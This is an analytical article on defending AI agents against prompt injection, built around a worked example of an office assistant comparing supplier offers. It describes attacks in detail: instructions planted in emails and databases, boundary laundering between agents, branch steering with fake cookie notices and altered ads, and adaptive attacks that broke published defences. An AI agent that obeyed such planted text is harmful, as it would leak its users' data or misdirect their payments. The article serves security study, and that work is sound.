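The Decoder objects that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams is misleading. People can learn to recognise scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do.

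This objection is strong when the agent obeys text that has no authority. A human assistant wouldn't normally treat a sentence in a supplier's email as the manager's request just because it was written in the manager's style. Ye and colleagues found that models are prone to a similar mistake, which advice to users can't fix. Comparing the problem to ordinary fraud understates how unusual it is.

The objection is much weaker for the forged certificate, which could also fool a human buyer and which separating instructions from data would not stop. The comparison is useful here because measures that protect the buyer, such as checking the register, also protect the assistant. The difference in training is also smaller than The Decoder suggests, since developers can train models to recognise deception, as companies train their staff.

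The evidence for OpenAI's expectation about very capable models is mixed so far. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, newer agents accepted fewer falsehoods than older ones, but still accepted many. In DECEPTICON, larger models appeared more vulnerable to deceptive websites. Neither study tested anything close to a maximally intelligent model.

Intelligence also can't replace missing information. Even a perfectly rational assistant that sees only the certificate should be just 63% confident that the supplier is sound, because more than a third of such suppliers would be unsound. A more capable assistant could do better by realising that it needs the register and finding it. OpenAI's prediction is therefore more plausible for agents that can check claims than for agents that must decide from what an attacker sends them. OpenAI doesn't rely on this prediction for security, and recommends limiting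 the damage a deceived agent can do.

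## Limits placed outside the model

OpenAI advises limiting the damage because it assumes that someone will eventually deceive the agent. A company can have ordinary program code or a person enforce limits on the agent. These limits still hold when the model accepts false information or follows instructions from an unauthorized source.

### Sources, sinks and dangerous combinations

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering, to decide where such limits belong. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for the attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link.

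The office assistant's sources are the suppliers' emails, and its sinks are outgoing email, web addresses and the payment account. The first supplier's email contains both the order to forward the competing bids, which leads to outgoing email, and the forged certificate, which leads to the payment account. Closing a sink stops every attack that ends there, even if nobody recognises the attack.

Some agent actions need stricter limits than others. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, describes an agent that reviews a stranger's code and finds a planted comment telling it to upload the programmer's secret key. Restoring a saved copy of the project can't undo the upload, but hiding files outside the project from the agent and blocking connections to unapproved servers both help prevent it. The slides recommend letting the agent edit project files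 freely, since the programmer can undo the edits, and strictly controlling anything that leaves the machine.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the external communication, but users who connect tools from different developers can recreate the combination. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

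The office assistant has the whole trifecta. It has to read untrusted content, because reading the suppliers' offers is its job. The company could take away its outgoing email, but a payment reference could still carry a rival's price to the payee. The trifecta also covers only data theft, and an assistant with no private data to steal could still pay the wrong supplier.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes something or communicates externally. Meta's example is an email agent that has all three because it reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces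 Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The assistant breaks this rule too, so the manager would have to approve the payment. The company could instead split the job between a session that reads the offers but can't pay and one that pays but never sees an email. The paying session still has to be told which supplier won, and that answer is based on text the suppliers wrote. A free-text answer can carry an injection, but an answer restricted to the three supplier names could at worst name the wrong one.

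### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask what more restricted agents can do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

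| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice only through the user's own message |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
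| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message before the model replies | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply |

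An action selector would be nearly useless for comparing offers because the model never receives the results of its actions. The other patterns let the assistant do more of the task but also leave the attacker more influence.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that searches for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A malicious file can still trick the model that reads it into calling it an invoice, but the pattern limits the attacker to what a convincing forged invoice could have achieved.

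### CaMeL, step by step

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on it in CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. For the office assistant, the steps would be as follows.

1. A *privileged model* reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
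2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It makes the tool calls and stores the results as variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes the email to a *quarantined model*. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values computed from other values keep a record of where they came from.
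5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policies. These are short functions that examine the tool, its arguments and their tags, and either allow or deny the call.

A simplified program for the supplier task might look like this:

```
mails  = find_emails("supplier offers")
offers = [extract(mail, price, delivery, certificate, deposit)
          for mail in mails]
winner = ask_reader("Which offer is best?", offers,
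                    answer = an offer number)
payee  = approved_suppliers[mails[winner].sender].account
pay(payee, offers[winner].deposit)
tell_manager(winner, offers)
```

The functions `extract` and `ask_reader` call the quarantined model. The list `approved_suppliers` comes from the company's own records. Suppose one policy allows payments only to accounts on that list and only up to the finance department's £1,000 cap.

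The first supplier's instruction to forward the bids now reaches only the quarantined model. That model might follow it and return nonsense instead of a delivery date, but it can't send email, and no line of the program emails a supplier, so the bids aren't forwarded.

CaMeL does not stop the forged certificate, even though every part of it works correctly. The quarantined model records that the first supplier has a certificate, then selects that supplier's offer as the best. The account is on the approved list and the deposit is under the cap, so the program pays.

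If the supplier's email contains an injected instruction to answer "offer 1" and the quarantined model follows it, `winner` is wrong in the same way. CaMeL limits the result to a wrong value, but it doesn't stop the quarantined model from confusing commands with data.

A stricter policy could refuse to use any value that a supplier has influenced. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example for payments, in a notation called temporal logic:

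AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬( recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted ) )

AG means "at every point on every path through the program", so whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may depend on untrusted text. The supplier program breaks this rule because `winner`, which determines the payee, comes from the emails. The rule would block payment to the dishonest supplier, but also to both honest ones, because the manager asked the assistant to choose based on what suppliers wrote.

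### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies only when the program reaches a tool call. If the program is bound to break a rule at the end, running the earlier steps wastes time and money. Checking one call at a time also makes it hard to enforce requirements about the whole run, such as a rule that every support ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of all the states the program could pass through, marks which values are trusted in each state, and uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, CaMeLoT sends a description of it to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. For the office assistant, a rule might require the manager's approval before any payment. The check would reject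 the program above before any email was opened, and the privileged model could add a line asking for approval.

CaMeLoT treats every loop as one that might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also keeps CaMeL's checks at run time, because some facts, such as the size of the deposit, aren't known until then.

### When agents direct other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, even if each one follows its own program perfectly.

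In their example, a coordinating agent fetches job applicants' details from a database agent, has them summarised, and instructs a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Someone has planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's privileged model never receives it, but the coordinator's program pastes the summary, which contains the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats that message as a user request, so its own privileged model reads the planted instruction as trusted text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*.

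They also prove that any system of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool can fail in this way if the agents can freely pass on what their tools return.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's privileged model can use the data by name but never read it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, with 949 attacked cases per model. The table shows attack success rates.

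| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every successful attack on an individual CaMeL agent used boundary laundering. Most of the measured benefit comes from the two models that did worst without protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided, which Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute partly to the attacks in the benchmark. They warn that stronger, adaptive attacks have beaten every leading model in other tests. CaMeL's guarantee matters most against such attacks, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising them.

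### What CaMeL costs

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo found it much more secure than defences based on prompts or on hiding unneeded tools, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. They measured a larger loss on 112 professional tasks that a coordinator shares among four agents. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two.

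Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for results it will never see. An ordinary agent can open a file to see its layout, but a CaMeL agent has to know the layout beforehand, so the researchers added a description of every tool's output. A company would have to do the same for its own tools.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the time needed to write the program, rewrite it after errors and make extra calls to the quarantined model. The policies also take work and don't transfer easily. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of one comparison because a generic stand-in couldn't reproduce its interpreter and benchmark-specific policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, so their figures show only the effect of fixing the program in advance.

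### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced, keeps the normal agent loop. The planning model chooses one step at a time and can respond to what it learns. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which can list who might have written it, and a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it. When the agent combines *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

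writers(*x* with *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the manager is allowed to read both offers, but each supplier is allowed to read only its own. Only the manager is then allowed to read a table comparing the two offers, and either supplier could have influenced that table.

FIDES can enforce two main policies with these labels. It allows a consequential action only if untrusted data has influenced neither the decision to act nor the details of the action. It allows information to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A company can relax the rule on actions for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing text from the web in the body.

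FIDES puts untrusted text, such as a supplier's email, into variables and shows the planning model only their names. If the planning model read the email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would block a payment. Instead, it can ask a quarantined model about a variable and specify the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to hold an injected command, so a policy may let the planning model read and act on it.

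This works well against commands but not against false evidence. A choice among three offers carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, and a dishonest supplier only needs to control that choice.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. After they corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. This protection greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. The table shows the percentage completed when there was no attack.

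| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of the lost utility came from GPT-4o misusing the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other losses were deliberate. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted. The office assistant would have the same trouble with the manager's instruction to follow the purchasing guide, unless the company labelled the guide as trusted.

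The labels also don't show whether a decision is sensible. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The agent saw a large amount, judged the transaction suspicious without reading its description, and changed the password. The change broke no policy because only trusted data had influenced the decision.

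### What the guarantees leave open

In a design like CaMeL, untrusted text can't add a step to the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this in a formal model of dual-LLM agents. It also states that an injection can still make an answer wrong, and that the program then uses that answer.

A wrong answer can also leak a secret. Suppose the program tells the first supplier "yes" or "no" depending on whether its offer is the best. An injection could make the quarantined model answer "yes" only if a rival's price is below £5,000. The supplier would then learn something about the rival's bid from the reply, even though neither reply contains confidential data. Tags that follow values from one variable to the next miss this, because the secret affects only which line of the program runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a similar example, and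 Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in FIDES. They accept it because closing it completely would block too much legitimate work.

An attacker can use such choices to do harm as well as to learn secrets. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues named this *branch steering* in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (January 2026). The attacker gives the agent false information so that it follows a branch that is already in the program but that the user wouldn't have wanted in that situation.

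Researchers adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. The agent's program is written before the screen's contents are known, so it has to cover many possibilities. The programs for these tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. At many branches, the quarantined model looks at the screen and answers a question, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. Each of these answers gives an attacker a chance to steer the program.

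In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Almost any browsing program includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code exposed the fake in one advertisement format but not in another. In a second attack, the researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the quarantined model reported false but plausible positions for the things it was looking for. This attack got past their strongest check, a separate model that reviewed each answer.

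Policies are hard to write for agents that act by clicking on a screen. A policy for a payment tool can check the payee and the amount, but a click at a given point could close a notice or confirm a transfer, depending on what is displayed.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models when allowed five attempts per task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the protected agent completed 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

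### Limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on its STEER-Bench benchmark, steering succeeded in 94.4% of cases against a standard computer-use agent and 89.5% against a plain dual-LLM agent. Fixing the dual-LLM agent's program in advance therefore gave little protection against attacks designed for its branches.

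Their defence, COBRA, fixes the program and the limits on each branch before the agent sees any web page. A trusted model states which sites and tools each branch may use and what values it may send. COBRA then checks the web requests that the agent's clicks produce, because a request shows what action is being taken, such as approving a loan, while the click alone may not. If the task needs an important value that no trusted source can supply, such as an account number, COBRA asks the user for it before starting.

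None of the 199 attacks in STEER-Bench succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the dual-LLM agent's utility when there was no attack. When the researchers switched off the protection that a group of attacks targeted, between 55% and 100% of those attacks succeeded, so the protections had been blocking them.

STEER-Bench counts an attack as successful when a harmful action breaks the limits in force at that point, and COBRA enforces those limits. The perfect score is therefore little evidence of how COBRA handles harmful choices that the limits permit. COBRA lets an untrusted value select a branch as long as the value satisfies the limits. The office assistant's limits would have to permit a payment to any of the three suppliers, so the forged certificate could still determine which one the assistant pays.

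### Permissions, spending caps and Safe Url

Simpler limits can protect agents that use none of these designs. The oldest is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised there. For example, the office assistant needs to read the three offers, but its login may open every mailbox in the company.

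Setting permissions by hand for every task would be tedious, so Progent, a system that *Evolution Under Fire* tests, has a model write them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Code then enforces them. An attacker can't influence these permissions through an email, but the model that writes them can still misread the request and allow too much.

A spending cap limits the loss even when the agent pays for the wrong reason. In OpenAI's customer-service comparison, software enforces such a cap on the refunds each customer can get. The cap has to cover the total as well as each payment. If the agent can make any number of payments of up to £1,000, twenty payments could cost the company £20,000.

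A spending cap is one of the few limits that help against the forged certificate, because it applies whatever the agent believes. But it limits only the money spent. If the manager goes on to buy an unsafe product, the harm could be far greater than losing the deposit.

OpenAI's Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, for example inside a web address. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to complete the task. Safe Url also covers page visits in Atlas and searches in ChatGPT's deep research feature. OpenAI describes it as a backstop for the rare cases in which an attacker has already manipulated the model.

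This kind of check tests only whether information from the conversation is leaving, so it could catch the invitation to upload the offers to the supplier's "comparison page", but it wouldn't stop a payment that discloses no secrets.

### Human approval

When the rules don't establish whether an action is safe, the harness can pause and request a person's approval. This helps only if the person reviews the action carefully. Meta's rule relies on human approval for any agent with all three risky properties, and Safe Url relies on it for some transfers.

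Several of these researchers expect human reviewers' attention to fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Costa and colleagues mention confirmation fatigue and attackers who deceive the person giving approval. UT Austin tells students that they *will* click through routine prompts, and that they should decide beforehand which actions must never become routine.

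These warnings are plausible, but they don't include measurements. UT Austin's slides give no figure for how often people approve a harmful action. A hypothetical example shows why they might. If the assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the manager will see a malicious one about every 200 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

Some developers are making their agents ask for approval less often. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made auto mode, which does this for its programming agent Claude Code, the default on several of its plans. This avoids approval fatigue but moves most of the decisions back to software.

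A company can also ask for approval once per task instead of once per step. Foerster and colleagues point out that when a program is written in advance, the user can inspect it before it runs. For the supplier task, the manager could read six lines and see that they include a payment but no emails to suppliers. But the manager would approve the program before the agent has read the offers, and so couldn't yet judge the choice of supplier.

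If the assistant writes the request for approval of the payment, it may not mention how weak its evidence is. The interpreter could instead write the request from its own records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this approach may make human checks more effective. The manager would then read that the assistant wants to pay the first supplier £800, and that it chose this supplier based only on text the suppliers wrote.

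## How much resistance current agents show

How strict these outer limits need to be depends on how often attacks on the agent succeed. Developers now publish success rates, but these vary enormously. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a rate of 0% for attacks on a coding agent and 78.6% for attacks on an agent that operates a graphical interface. Each figure came from 200 attempts without extra safeguards. A resistance figure therefore means little without a description of the test.

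### From test case to score

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, the benchmark used in many of the experiments described earlier. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack channel, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks in total. One banking case might run as follows.

1. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file.
2. The attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.
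3. The simulated bank contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the text of a file. The benchmark fills them with a message asking for the attacker's goal.
4. The agent reads, calls tools and stops when it considers the task finished.
5. Two short programs inspect the result. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, and the other checks whether the attacker received any money.

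Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. The second program's results give the attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs instead of a language model as the judge because a model would have to read the injected text, and an injection that fooled the agent could fool the judge too.

An attack can fail even when the agent accepts the attacker's task, because the agent may not manage to complete it. In the original AgentDojo tests, on models from 2024, the more capable models were often easier to attack, since weaker ones tended to fail at the attacker's task. One travel attack never succeeded against GPT-4o. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic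 Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can also check whether an agent is able to do the attacker's task by giving it the task as an ordinary user request.

An attack's success also depends on its wording. AgentDojo's standard "important message" attack tells the agent to complete the attacker's task before the user's, and uses the names of the user and the model. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when both names were correct, and in 23.2% when the user's name was wrong.

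These attacks test for instruction-hierarchy failures. AgentDojo presents each attacker's goal as an instruction to the agent, so an agent that knew where the text came from and gave it the right priority would ignore the instruction. Without that instruction, the text would usually contain nothing to mislead the agent. A good AgentDojo score is therefore almost no evidence about whether the forged safety certificate would mislead an agent.

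Debenedetti and colleagues mention a case closer to the certificate, in which a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one hotel's listing contains an injection that makes the model choose it. Keeping the planning model away from the listings wouldn't help, because the attacker only wants to change the answer that comes back. The hotel could also get the same result with fake reviews, which contain no instruction to detect.

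### Why the number of attempts matters

If attempts are independent, an agent that resists 99% of them will probably fail at least once against an attacker who sends it a hundred emails. The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives about a 10% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and about 63% after a hundred.

Measured results can be well below what the formula predicts. Gray Swan, a security company that organises contests to break AI systems, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks in 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts succeeded. The table compares the measured results for repeated attempts with two calculations. The first applies the formula to the 4.7% rate. The second assumes that 37% of the scenarios are immune and that each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success.

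| Attempts | Measured | Every scenario alike | Some scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The second calculation fits much better, though its two assumptions were chosen to fit these three numbers, and other mixtures would fit too. It shows how an average can mislead in both directions. Repeated attempts help the attacker less than the simple formula predicts, because some scenarios resist every attempt. But in the vulnerable scenarios, at least one of a hundred attempts almost always succeeds. A company whose agent does that kind of work would be far less safe than the 4.7% average suggests.

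Attempts also stop being independent when an attacker revises each email after seeing the last one fail. The chance of success then rises over successive attempts, as OpenAI found when it trained an attacker against GPT-5-Mini-R. If the attacker has practised on a private copy of the agent, each victim receives only the email that worked, so the success rate for a single attempt badly understates the danger.

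### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences with methods adjusted to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero.

They used four kinds of attacker:

- *Gradient-based* attackers use the target model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would help.
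- *Reinforcement-learning* attackers are language models that train on their own successes and failures.
- *Search-based* attackers keep a pool of promising injections and have a language model vary them.
- *Human* attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online contest.

The automated attackers all generate injections, score them against the defended system, and use the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attackers unreliable and recommend working directly with text.

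The table gives the main results. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, while the others defend against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks tool output with special delimiters and tells the model to ignore instructions inside them | Above 95% |
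| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the tool output | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised protective prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the safe response | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter incoming text | Above 90% |
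| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The twelfth defence was Data Sentinel, whose decoy task the attackers evaded, as described earlier.

The successful attacks exploited the assumptions behind each defence. Prompt sandwiching reminds the agent of the user's task, so the attackers presented the malicious action as a step that the task required. MELON checks for tool calls that recur when the agent is only summarising, so the attackers added a condition that deactivated the injection during a summary. Many of the injections that passed the filters looked like ordinary office policy.

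These attacks work partly by misleading the agent. An agent that accepts a false "required step" may be obeying someone other than the user, but it may also wrongly believe that the user's task requires the step. Adaptive attackers look for whatever succeeds, so if a defence blocks blunt commands, they have reason to write plausible claims instead.

Meta SecAlign is the clearest example of how little fixed test sets reveal about resistance to a determined attacker. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives the same reason for making the company's test attacks as strong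 as possible.

On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Comparing one program with several hundred people isn't quite fair, but real attackers can also be numerous.

The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a filter, could see its confidence score after each try. The tests show that someone can break these defences, but they don't measure how often a dishonest supplier would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They didn't test any design like CaMeL.

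Some later results against adaptive attackers are better. PIPETTE held the success rates of two adaptive searches to 10% or less on the models compared earlier. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. Of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% after Anthropic added improved safeguards. Google's gains were smaller. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, a model from 2025.

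In each of these tests, the defence's own developers chose the attackers. A better attacker might still break the defence, which is why Nasr and colleagues argue that no test can prove a defence secure.

### Public contests

Open contests partly solve this problem by letting outsiders choose the attacks. Dziemian (2026) describes one that Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and some attempts succeeded against every model.

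The finding that no model was immune doesn't distinguish a fairly safe agent from an unsafe one. If contestants spread their attempts evenly, each model faced about 21,000, and a model that resisted 99.9% of them would still have failed about 21 times. Each model's failure rate is more informative, but it combines beginners' attempts with experts', and early guesses with attacks that contestants had refined for days.

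After a contest, the organisers can also collect the attacks and run them on newer models. The collection becomes a fixed test set, although a harder one than most, because people wrote the attacks while trying to win.

### What developers report for recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses such a collection, with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests earlier that year. Anthropic's latest figures here are for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The Decoder and Schneier on Security have reported on them. Anthropic has released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) dates from September.

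| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Who ran it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use | 15 per scenario | On | Gray Swan | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per attempt | Unclear | OpenAI | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark | 1 | Unclear | Published by Anthropic | 0.2% |
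| Claude Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | Unclear | Published by Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use | Average per attempt | Off | Anthropic | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use | Average per attempt | On | Anthropic | 0.5% |

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be reliably compared, even though both come from Gray Swan's attacks and allow 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 27.0% in OpenAI's report but 20.0% in the Anthropic figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The attacks or settings probably differed, and we can't tell how Astra would have done on Anthropic's version.

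Comparisons within one report are safer than comparisons across reports. On Anthropic's version, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark. On OpenAI's version, the rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Both companies' agents have become harder to hijack with this kind of attack.

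Opus 4.8's resistance to attacks depends heavily on the software around the model. According to figures VentureBeat takes from Anthropic's May 2026 report, nearly a third of attacks succeeded against the model with written reasoning switched on and no safeguards, compared with one in 200 when safeguards were added. A company that runs the model in its own harness may not get all of those safeguards, and should then expect a rate closer to a third.

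OpenAI's internal rate of 0.21% may also partly reflect how well Astra learned to resist one particular attacker. The attacks in the test come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra. The corresponding rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages don't estimate the chance of a breach in actual use.

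The most demanding automated tests in OpenAI's report involve dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026 and that run on Astra. Dots are similar to the office assistant, since they read new email without waiting for a request. No attack succeeded in either of two tests. In the first, each of 100 runs delivered 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks. In the second, GPT-Red knew the agent's tools and its rules for asking permission, and it repeatedly rewrote a single email based on the agent's responses. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 separate series.

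An agent that never fails in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true chance of failure in a run is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For 100 runs, this falls to 5% when *r* is about 3%. Zero failures in 100 runs is therefore consistent with any true failure rate from zero to about 3%.

According to OpenAI, human testers found that dots resisted hidden instructions and attachments well, but early testing exposed weaknesses in how they handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios. Known vulnerabilities remain. OpenAI says they are hard to reproduce and require a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user requests or advanced techniques.

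### Whether anyone measures judgement separately

Most of these tests, like AgentDojo, plant instructions and count how often the agent follows them. One test in OpenAI's report on dots comes closer to measuring judgement. The researchers gave the agent misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, then checked whether it examined the underlying evidence and stayed within the user's permission. The agent did both in all 151 tasks.

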